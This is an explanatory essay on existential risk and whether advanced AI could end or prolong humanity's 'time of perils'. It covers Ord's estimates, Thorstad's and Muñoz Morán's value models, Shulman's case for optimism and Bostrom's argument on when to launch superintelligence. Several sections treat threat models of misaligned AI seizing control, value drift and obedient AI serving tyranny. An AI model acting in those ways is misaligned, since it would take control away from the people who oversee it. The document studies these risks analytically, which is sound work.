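# Whether advanced AI could end the time of perils or prolong it

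## Existential risk, the time of perils and the place of advanced AI

An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. Scholars began to think about the possibility in 1945 because of nuclear weapons, and have since also considered climate change, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them believe the danger is high now but will fall to almost nothing if humanity survives the next few centuries. They call such a temporary period of high danger a "time of perils". AI is the largest source of risk in the best-known estimate of the present danger, and it is also the reason people most often give for expecting the danger to pass.

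### Catastrophe, risk and hazard rate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), sorts existential catastrophes into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. A civilization that survived the invention of advanced AI and destroyed itself ten thousand years later would belong in this last class. Anyone who expects the time of perils to end is assuming that such cases will be rare.

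Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) did much to popularise the subject, uses a shorter list: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch of the Los Angeles Review of Books, he described a ruined planet on which the survivors remain foragers forever, and a "world in chains" under a totalitarian regime nobody can remove. Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anyone dies of it. On this view, an AI catastrophe could happen on the day people lose control of the future, whether or not they notice.

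Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, usually quoted per century. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, given that none has happened before. If the hazard rate is a constant *r* per century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the average wait for the catastrophe is 1/*r* centuries. The Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction per year. At that rate, *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance of surviving one century at barely 90 per cent, the chance of extinction within 5,000 years at 99.3 per cent, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years at less than one in 22,000. Humanity can have a very long future only if the hazard rate falls close to zero and stays there.

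### Ord's estimates

Ord went through the estimates from his book in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The estimates cover the hundred years from the book's publication.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
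| Other dangers from human activity, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

The figure for natural causes has the firmest support. *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural extinction risk had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion, so the true rate must be far lower. At 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance would be about 82 per cent, which fits the record. Ord acknowledges that the argument covers only dangers that have not been growing, and that it works better for extinction than for collapse or dystopia.

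No comparable record exists for dangers that people create. Ord estimates an even chance that someone will build something more intelligent than humanity within the century and, if that happens, a one in five chance that humanity loses control of its future, which puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10. His total of 1 in 6 for all existential risks already allows for people recognising the risks and acting on them. If the world went on mostly ignoring them, he would put the total at about 1 in 3.

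These are Ord's own guesses, and he warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* doubts that anyone can know even the order of magnitude so well. It also questions what the AI figure covers. Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, and he leaves open whether the 1 in 10 includes them. If it does not, his total for AI should be higher. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues instead that AI and engineered pandemics are far less dangerous than Ord contends, and that the present century is therefore not special. This objection is fundamental, because if the risk is low today, there is no time of perils for AI to end.

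Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put existential risk for the century at 10 to 20 per cent. This supports Ord's total only weakly, because people who study extinction are more likely than others to be worried about it. Estimates of individual risks also change. In *The Precipice revisited*, four years after the book, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

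### The time of perils

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined many planets on which intelligent creatures discover science and soon afterwards make devices that could destroy them. Some civilizations set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought Earth's critical period would last a few centuries, so short a part of the planet's 4.5 billion years that a visitor arriving at a random moment would have less than one chance in 10 million of arriving during it.

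According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is unusually high now and will stay high for a limited period. If humanity survives that period, risk will drop to a low level and remain there. This second claim is much bolder than the first, and anyone who makes it has to explain how far risk will fall, how soon, and for how long, because how much humanity gains by surviving the present danger depends on the answers.

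Ord calls the period the Precipice and agrees with Sagan that it arose because humanity has been "growing powerful without growing commensurately wise". He thinks it can last only a handful of centuries, because a species that faces a one-in-six risk every century is unlikely to avoid catastrophe for long. That reasoning is sound, but it would hold equally well if the period ended in extinction, so the hypothesis's more hopeful claim, that humanity will reach safety, needs separate support.

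Ord expects existential risk to fall. In *The Precipice* he puts the risk for the coming century at 1 in 6, but guesses that humanity has about an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. At a constant 1 in 6 per century, the chance of avoiding one would drop below one half within four centuries. For the chance of never suffering one to be one half, the combined risk in all the centuries after the first can be only about 40 per cent, so the risk per century would have to fall quickly towards zero.

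### State risk and transition risk

Whether that is plausible depends partly on the kind of danger humanity faces. A family living on a flood plain faces a state risk, which comes from being where they are and accumulates with every year they stay, so they are safer if they leave soon. Someone crossing a busy road faces a transition risk, which comes from the crossing itself and ends at the far pavement. Hurrying does not make the road safer.

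The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risks and transition (or "step") risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its example of a state risk is an asteroid impact, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. It suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. The entry also infers that most existential risk lies in transitions, because most of it comes from human activity.

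Risks that humans create are not necessarily temporary. Nuclear arsenals endanger the world for as long as they exist. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs are another example. A reader who replied to the forum essay *The discount rate is not zero* pointed out that a level of risk that is acceptable with ten such laboratories might be too high with a hundred. Whether the risk from AI would pass or persist is an open question, and a good part of the case for a time of perils depends on the answer.

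### What advanced AI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. AI is aligned when it reliably pursues the goals its designers or users intend, and misaligned when it does not. An AI that is aligned in this sense can still behave badly, for example by faithfully serving a would-be dictator.

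Ord is concerned about advanced AI because chimpanzees live at the mercy of humans, who are no stronger but can think, learn and cooperate better. A machine that outdid humans at these things could take humanity's dominant position. Ord told Fitch that the people working on the obvious remedy, giving the machine the right goals, have found it harder than outsiders might expect and are among the leading voices of concern.

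*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argues that increasingly capable AI systems could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. It judged the systems of 2020 too limited to pose such a risk, but developers have since released far more capable ones, so that judgement does not automatically apply to the AI of late 2026. Forecasts of human-level AI have long varied widely. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2025, and a 50 per cent chance by 2061. The first date has passed without such machines. Respondents in Asia expected them in about 30 years, and those in North America in 74.

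The same researchers gave a median probability of 20 per cent to an "extremely good" long-run outcome and 5 per cent to an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction. Critch and Krueger see AI as both a source of existential risk and a way to reduce it, since safe and powerful AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes.

### Seven reasons to expect safety

The researcher Carl Shulman gave the most compact case for the hopeful half of the hypothesis in September 2022, in a comment under *The discount rate is not zero*. He thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe approaches zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, for seven reasons:

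1. Wealth and technology will make humanity immune to natural disasters.
2. Cheap and ubiquitous detection, barriers and sterilization will do the same for biological threats.
3. Advanced technology will protect neutral countries from nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war.
4. Cheap local production will shorten supply chains, so that economies can regrow after a disruption.
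5. Settlements in space will survive a disaster that strikes one place.
6. Aligned AI will block threats from misaligned AI, and many other threats as well.
7. Advanced technology will make stable policies possible. Shulman's example is a force of AI police that enforces treaties against wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

Several of these would help humanity survive a catastrophe, or recover from one, without making it less likely. Shelter from nuclear winter would not protect against a hostile superintelligence, and a colony on Mars might not help much either. Since AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total risk, much of the argument depends on the sixth reason. Only the seventh directly concerns how long safety would last. Shulman supports it with the general claim that the world will keep "bouncing around" until it reaches a stable situation and then stay there.

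However, a stable outcome can also be disastrous. Extinction is perfectly stable, and a tyranny with incorruptible AI police might be nearly so. Writers on the long-term future use the term lock-in for an event after which some feature of the world, such as who rules or by what values, is very unlikely to change. Shulman's seventh reason is in effect a prediction of lock-in, and it supports optimism only if what gets locked in is good. He puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe condition at more than 50 per cent, and believes that Ord does too.

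### Three positions on AI

On the most hopeful view, advanced AI ends the time of perils. Once aligned AI is strong enough, it lowers every large risk, including those unrelated to AI, and keeps them low. Shulman's sixth and seventh reasons support this view. It involves the steepest and most lasting fall in risk, but also the most demanding assumptions about AI, which must be capable, remain aligned indefinitely, and answer to people or rules that deserve its obedience.

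A more modest view treats AI as a danger that humanity faces only once, so the risk from AI disappears after the first superintelligence is built safely. If Ord's 1 in 10 risk from AI vanished after this century and his other estimates stayed the same, the remaining risk would be about 9 per cent per century, and humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving eight more centuries. Building superintelligence safely would therefore end the time of perils only if something, perhaps AI itself, also lowered the other risks.

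The third position is that AI is a lasting danger. *The discount rate is not zero* argues that an AI system could start out aligned and become misaligned later, and that societies would have to guard AI against theft and manipulation for as long as it exists, much as they guard nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, barriers to dangerous technology keep falling and people keep inventing new threats. The essay estimates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 1.2 per cent per century. That risk is far below Ord's figure for the present century but still far too high for the long future Shulman has in mind.

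Existential risk might even rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, in which the hazard rate rises with consumption. The expected time to extinction is then √(π/(2*εg*)), where *g* is the growth rate that AI brings and *ε* is the strength of the link between consumption and risk. If growth is four times as fast, the expected time halves. The model assumes this link and also assumes that AI does nothing to reduce existential risk, whereas Shulman expects aligned AI to reduce it.

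## How far, how fast and for how long risk would have to fall

Arithmetic can help determine how much safer the future has to become before it makes sense to speak of a time of perils. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad calculated how much good it does to reduce existential risk this century under different assumptions about later centuries. He found that the reduction does rather little good if later centuries stay as dangerous as this one, but an enormous amount if risk soon drops to almost nothing and stays there.

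### If the danger never passes

Thorstad starts from a model that Ord devised. Let *v* be the value of one century of human existence and *r* the risk of catastrophe in each century. Suppose that neither ever changes and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then the value of each century, multiplied by the chance that humanity survives it, added up over all centuries:

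*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Thorstad uses 20 per cent per century as a round figure for the pessimistic view of present risk. At that level the entire future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999*v*.

If this century's risk falls by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and later centuries' risk stays the same, the chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival secures the value of this century and everything expected after it, which totals *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. A higher starting risk makes the cut larger in percentage points, but it shortens the expected future in the same proportion. Even eliminating this century's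 risk would gain only *v*.

Thorstad tries several ways around this limit. If the value of each century grows linearly over time, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk gains 0.5*v*. If it grows quadratically, the same cut gains 4.5*v*. A permanent cut does not help much either. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century gains five-ninths of *v*. Lowering it by nine-tenths gains only 45*v*, because at a risk of 2 per cent per century humanity would still last only about 50 centuries on average. In all these versions, a given improvement tends to be worth less the more dangerous the world is.

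### If the danger passes

The picture changes when risk is high for a while and then falls. Let the perilous period last *N* centuries at risk *r*, after which the risk is *q* per century for ever. By the same formula as before, a future that starts in safety is worth *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*. To reach it, humanity has to survive this century and then the other *N* − 1 perilous ones. A cut of *f* in this century's risk therefore gains

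*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *v* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × (1 − *q*)/*q*

The term before the plus sign is the extra value humanity can expect during the perilous centuries, and it is always smaller than *v*. Any large gain comes from the term after the plus sign, which is the improved chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety. The table shows the gain from a 10 per cent cut when the perilous risk is 20 per cent per century.

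| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

(At one point Thorstad's text attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1 per cent. His formula and his own table give 16 there.)

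If the time of perils lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving it, so the level of risk afterwards hardly matters. But that level matters more than anything else if the perils last only two centuries. To reach the largest figure in the table, risk has to fall two-thousandfold, to about the level Ord assigns to natural dangers. People would have to stop adding noticeably to the risk that nature already poses.

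### Why the argument comes down to AI

Thorstad then considers reasons to expect such a fall. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but he doubts that a few colonies could soon protect it from engineered diseases or a hostile superintelligence, which make up most of the risk. He thinks the best argument is probably Leopold Aschenbrenner's, that richer societies will spend more on safety. But he objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst dangers come from new technology, and that it relies on societies spending their resources optimally.

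Thorstad also considers the hope, which Sagan and Ord share, that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. One form of wisdom is unity, since a country that ignores foreigners undervalues protection against a global catastrophe. If a country with at least 5 per cent of the world's people began to care about everyone, the number of people it was protecting, and so the importance it gave to the problem, would grow at most twentyfold. That is far short of a two-thousandfold fall in risk. His calculation leaves out future generations, to whom a wiser civilization might also give more weight, but he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

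Thorstad deals with AI in a footnote. He acknowledges that superintelligence might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but says the questions involved are too hard to address in one paper. Readers of a summary by Riley Harris disagreed about this. One objected that AGI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils, so leaving it out makes a straw man of their view. Another replied that a paper should be about one thing, and that the idea of a godlike AI that fixes everything forever is "severely unproven". The objection is fair against Thorstad's boldest conclusion, that the hypothesis is probably false. It doesn't affect his more useful finding, that people who believe present risk is very high need the time of perils if they also want to claim that reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

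In an October 2025 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that anyone who credits AI with the power to remove all risks has to explain where that power comes from, and that the explanation is always some version of the singularity hypothesis. By this he means the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds humanity's. He has argued against that claim at length. He also thinks present risk is much lower than the pessimists believe, so he does not hold the bleak view that his model describes.

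His demand for an explanation is reasonable, but accelerating growth is not the only possible answer. The table requires AI to become capable enough within a few centuries, and steady progress might achieve that. Much less capable systems could also help with particular dangers, by spotting a new germ early or checking that a country is keeping a treaty, but they would leave the other dangers in place.

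### Does a moderate chance of safety suffice?

Shulman replied to arithmetic of this kind in his comment under *The discount rate is not zero*, as part of his case for expecting safety. He cited the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when people are unsure which discount rate is correct, the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods. Existential risk works like a discount rate because it reduces the weight of each later century by the chance that humanity will not be there.

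Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent per century for ever or 0.01 per cent per century for ever. The average is about 10 per cent, and at a constant 10 per cent humanity would have one chance in 38,000 of lasting 100 centuries. But the actual chance is close to one half, because humanity would almost certainly survive if the risk were 0.01 per cent. Shulman concludes that if a robustly safe state is more than 50 per cent likely, humanity's life expectancy is, on a logarithmic scale, almost as long as if safety were certain.

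The table supports Shulman. Its hopeful case is two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent, and the alternative is a risk that stays at 20 per cent for ever. Someone who gives the hopeful case a probability of 50 per cent should value the 10 per cent cut at about 80*v*. At 10 per cent probability the figure is 16*v*, and at 1 per cent it is 1.7*v*. It falls to 0.1*v*, the value in a world that never becomes safe, only when the probability is tiny, say one in 100,000. So doubting the time of perils is not enough to refute Shulman. However, his 50 per cent is the chance of reaching safety, including the chance of surviving until then. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, that chance can be 50 per cent only if the perils last three centuries or less.

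Another critic of Thorstad's model objected that it treats survival in each century as independent of survival in the others. If humanity reaches the 80th century from now, that will probably be because the risk was lower than people had feared, not because humanity was lucky 79 times in a row. The critic compared this to a sports team that forecasters expect to win 30 per cent of its games. If it wins more than half of them over the season, it was probably a better team than they thought.

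The point is correct, and it is Weitzman's reasoning in another form. In the example with two equally likely worlds, surviving 20 centuries would reduce the probability of being in the dangerous one from one half to about 1 per cent. But survival can only strengthen a belief in safety that someone already had reason to hold. It also raises the probability of worlds that were safe all along, which doesn't help anyone who agrees with Ord that the risk today is high. Such a person needs the risk to fall from a high starting point, and still has to explain why it would.

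Thorstad made the same demand when readers pressed him. He conceded that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a short peril followed by deep and lasting safety would make reducing risk astronomically valuable. (Those assumptions must include that later centuries become much more valuable, since one millionth of 160*v* is next to nothing.) But he thinks the hypothesis describes a strange path, in which existential risk was moderate for a long time, has recently climbed and is still climbing, yet will soon drop to an almost unnoticeable level and never rise again. He argued that few quantities in nature behave like this, so without a specific reason to expect such a path, we should give the hypothesis a very low probability, perhaps less than one in a billion.

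One reader thought this far too harsh. The reader argued that history shows the risk used to be low and Ord's evidence suggests it is high now, so anyone who accepts both has already accepted the surprising part, the jump in risk. The remaining question is whether the risk will stay high or fall again, and many dangers in ordinary life do fall. A person who recovers from an infection or a gunshot wound, for example, usually returns to near their earlier risk of dying. Another reader answered that if large changes are rare, we should expect the present level to last, and that a quick fall to a very low level is only one way risk could decline.

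Thorstad's critic seems to me closer to the truth here, because a return to the old natural level of risk would be enough for the bottom row of the table. But the comparison with illness is incomplete, because the body ends an infection by destroying the germ, while people do not usually forget how to make a weapon. Returning to the old level would require something that keeps dangerous knowledge from being used, and people hope AI will do this.

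### What the AI version has to assume

David Bernard took that hope apart in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He lists 18 premises that may be necessary for the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable because aligned AI will end the time of perils. Some concern the present danger, some the value of future lives, and some moral theory. Five concern the fall in risk itself:

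- Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It also eliminates the risk from misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actor ever controls an AI that faithfully does what its controller wants.
- No unknown danger turns up that neither people nor AI had foreseen.

Keeping AI aligned indefinitely would require preventing both deliberate corruption and "value drift", in which the goals of successive systems gradually move away from humanity's. Bernard considers the research on this thin. He also warns that making AI safe could mean making it less capable, so the systems people can trust may be too weak to remove the other risks.

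If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the whole claim would have a 0.56 per cent chance of being true. At 50 per cent each, the chance would be 0.00038 per cent. Bernard offers these figures only as an illustration and warns of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which almost any claim can be made to look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and treating them as unrelated. His steps are related, since an AI able to prevent pandemics and wars is also more likely to be able to stop a hostile AI. Some, such as those about the welfare of farm animals, have no bearing on whether risk falls. Applying the same 75 per cent to the five premises about risk gives about 24 per cent. That is more than enough for Shulman's argument, though I doubt that the premises containing "indefinitely" and "ever" deserve 75 per cent each.

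### Perils that come back

Thorstad's other answer to his readers was that the details of the safe period matter, because risk might fall ten-thousandfold and still return every so often to today's level or worse. He said that today's destructive technologies and reckless leaders are unlikely to be the last. Suppose risk falls to 0.01 per cent after the two perilous centuries, but returns to 20 per cent for one century after every 100 safe ones. By his formula, the gain from the 10 per cent cut then falls from 160*v* to about 8*v*.

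Arvo Muñoz Morán's model in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* works in years instead of centuries and accepts any sequence of risks. In his worked example, the universe lasts 10,000 years. The annual risk is 0.2229 per cent for the first 100 years, which adds up to 20 per cent over the century, and 0.01 per cent after that. Halving the risk for only the first five years is worth about 28.6 times the value of the present year. By my calculation, it would be worth about 2.5 times that value if the risk did not fall after the first century. Most of the benefit of acting now therefore depends on a later drop in risk that the action does not cause.

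He calls the general case the Great Filters Hypothesis, in which humanity faces one or more periods of unusually high risk with calmer periods in between. The time of perils is the case with a single filter. If AI is the first filter, he suggests, a later one might be the death of the sun or a meeting with hostile aliens. He combined several paths of risk with several paths of value growth into 20 scenarios. Rethink Priorities reports that the value of reducing risk was finite in all of them, vast in only some, and heavily dependent on how long the reduction lasted.

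Comparing these studies requires care with units. A participant in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, an online discussion of the model, calculated that the model's default low risk of 0.01 per cent a year gives a 99 per cent chance of surviving each century. That is a risk of about 1 per cent per century, which matches the top row of Thorstad's table, not the bottom one.

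Muñoz Morán also proved that in scenarios like his the future has a finite expected value unless risk tends to zero. Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually, though at 0.01 per cent per century the average wait is a million years. Humanity has a chance of never suffering a catastrophe only if the risk keeps falling towards zero. If the risk began at 20 per cent per century and halved every century, that chance would be about 65 per cent.

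### Three questions for every case

The value of reducing risk now depends on how far the total risk from all sources later falls. Ord's estimates leave about 9 per cent per century if the danger from AI disappears and nothing else changes. If two perilous centuries at 20 per cent are followed by 9 per cent in every later century, the 10 per cent cut gains only 0.2*v*. Even a tenfold fall, from 20 per cent to 2, raises the gain to only 0.8*v*. One reader of Thorstad's paper found a much larger fall quite believable, since engineers routinely make aircraft and rockets thousands of times less likely to fail. But engineers learn from crashes, which nobody could do after an extinction, and aircraft do not usually face an opponent who studies their defences.

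Each century of delay at 20 per cent risk reduces the value of reaching safety by about a fifth, and ten centuries reduce it by nearly nine-tenths. One century of delay therefore loses much less value than a tenfold higher risk afterwards. Delay could even be worthwhile if it made the arrival of superintelligence safer, a trade-off that Bostrom has modelled in detail.

Thorstad's table assumes that the low risk lasts for ever. If it lasted for 100 centuries at 0.01 per cent and then went back to 20 per cent for good, the gain would be 1.7*v* instead of 160*v*, about the same as from a permanent risk of 1 per cent. If it lasted for 1,000 centuries, the gain would be about 15*v*. To keep the world safe for that long, an AI system and its successors would have to stay reliable for 100,000 years, roughly 20 times as long as people have had writing.

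## Superintelligence as a single risky operation

AI could end the time of perils most simply if humanity had to face the danger of superintelligence only once. If the first system turned out to be aligned, the danger would be over, and the system's abilities would protect people from then on. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) calculates how much risk people should accept in that case and how long they should wait before accepting it.

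Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months, though the risk on any given day is small. The operation may kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health. Bostrom argues that humanity resembles the patient because 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes radically. He expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases, reverse ageing and help to prevent wars and engineered pandemics.

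Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting approach. On this view extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations adds nothing to the harm. In Thorstad's calculation, by contrast, nearly all the value lies in later centuries. Bostrom left that impersonal view for future work.

### The 97 per cent threshold

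Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent.

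The general condition also allows for the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good life is in each case. Someone with a constant death rate *m* lives 1/*m* years on average, so the launch is worthwhile when (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, or

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁)/(*q*₁ · *m*₀)

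The threshold depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, so that people lived another 60 instead of 40, and quality of life stayed the same, it would drop to 33 per cent.

Bostrom calls that figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. He has reasons to expect better medicine, but he only assumes that no later catastrophe will cut these long lives short. The assumption hardly affects his argument. If existential risk stayed permanently at 20 per cent per century after a successful launch, life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to about 340, and the launch would still be worthwhile at any risk below 88 per cent. People who want to live longer could therefore reasonably choose the operation even if humanity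 always remained in peril. The surgery argument could be correct without giving any reason to think that the time of perils will end.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, while people go on dying of other causes. Bostrom supposes that the risk of a catastrophic launch starts at *p*₀ and shrinks by the same fraction every year, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). (A fall of 10 per cent a year corresponds to an *r* of about 0.105.) The launch date that gives the longest expected life is then

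*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. Put another way, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). From then on, ordinary deaths cost more expected years of life than further safety work saves. The table shows the waits that the formula gives, with 40 and 1,400 years as before.

| AI risk if launched today | Risk shrinks 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
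|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

When safety improves very fast, people don't need to wait long. When it improves very slowly, waiting gains them little, so they may as well launch unless the risk is extreme. Long waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a slow or moderate pace.

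Bostrom then supposes that people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, which makes the extra centuries count for less and strengthens the case for caution. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by 10 per cent a year, the best wait lengthens from 8 months to about 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the same people should launch at once. He also takes into account that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. This lengthens the waits somewhat but leaves the overall pattern the same.

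The best launch date also varies from person to person. With the same 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress, and no discounting, someone with 10 years to live should accept any risk below 48 per cent, while a child with 70 years to live should wait more than five years. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally gain from launching sooner, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch.

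### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work probably doesn't proceed at a constant pace, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, AGI does not yet exist, and researchers have to practise on weaker systems that may differ from it in kind. The second begins when developers have a system they could launch. Researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work, so he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at the pace of the first phase, and then very little progress.

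A month of delay adds the most safety at the start of the second phase. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to hurry through the first phase and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on his assumptions about the pace of each stage.

Researchers could also use the pause to learn how dangerous the system is. In a further model, Bostrom gives the true risk at the start of the second phase seven equally likely values, ranging from 1 to 99 per cent. Each time researchers cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe fails four tests in five, but the tests barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best plan is then to launch soon if the results are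 good and to keep working if they are bad. The delay is usually a year or two at most, but longer for systems that start out very risky.

He warns that a clumsy pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or push development into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A short pause could also become a permanent ban. He thinks a pause is least dangerous when the leading developer uses up its own lead, since it ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, so a pause of a year or more would usually need an agreement between rivals.

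### Objections to the surgery argument

The mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, but he found the paper shocking. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that Bostrom excludes future people, which he finds strange because Bostrom's earlier work gave them so much weight. He also thinks that Bostrom considers how long and how pleasant people's lives would be but mostly ignores what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Readers who replied to Bostrom online made the similar point that many people want their children to outlive them or humanity to continue, and that some do not want to live for centuries.

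Bostrom told readers that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, like a party in a parliament of moral theories, and that it is worth finding out what each party would vote for. He added that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. His paper discusses how people's love for their grandchildren favours a later launch, while their love for their parents favours an earlier one.

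Häggström anticipated this kind of answer and considers it an evasion. He says an author can publish a calculation that encourages haste and then deny having recommended anything. However, Bostrom names the person-affecting view in the abstract and again beside the surgery comparison in the conclusion, and he says the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

Häggström also asks who may decide. A patient consents to surgery, but nobody has asked the people who would undergo this operation. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but he doesn't demand unanimity because that would amount to a ban. The surgery paper does not discuss consent, although it shows that the best date for the operation for an 80-year-old may be a bad one for a child.

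Another reader pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death. For example, a small group might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude. If the bad outcome were 1,400 years of life as miserable as the good outcome is happy, the launch would be worthwhile only if the chance of misery were below about 49 per cent, rather than 97 per cent. Bostrom, by contrast, says the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. That is true only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

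Others asked why the world should not extend lives through ordinary medicine instead. Bostrom accepts that this would change when to launch superintelligence. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they could sensibly delay the launch for 50 years, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. He would welcome such medicine but says progress has been slow so far.

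### When humanity is the patient

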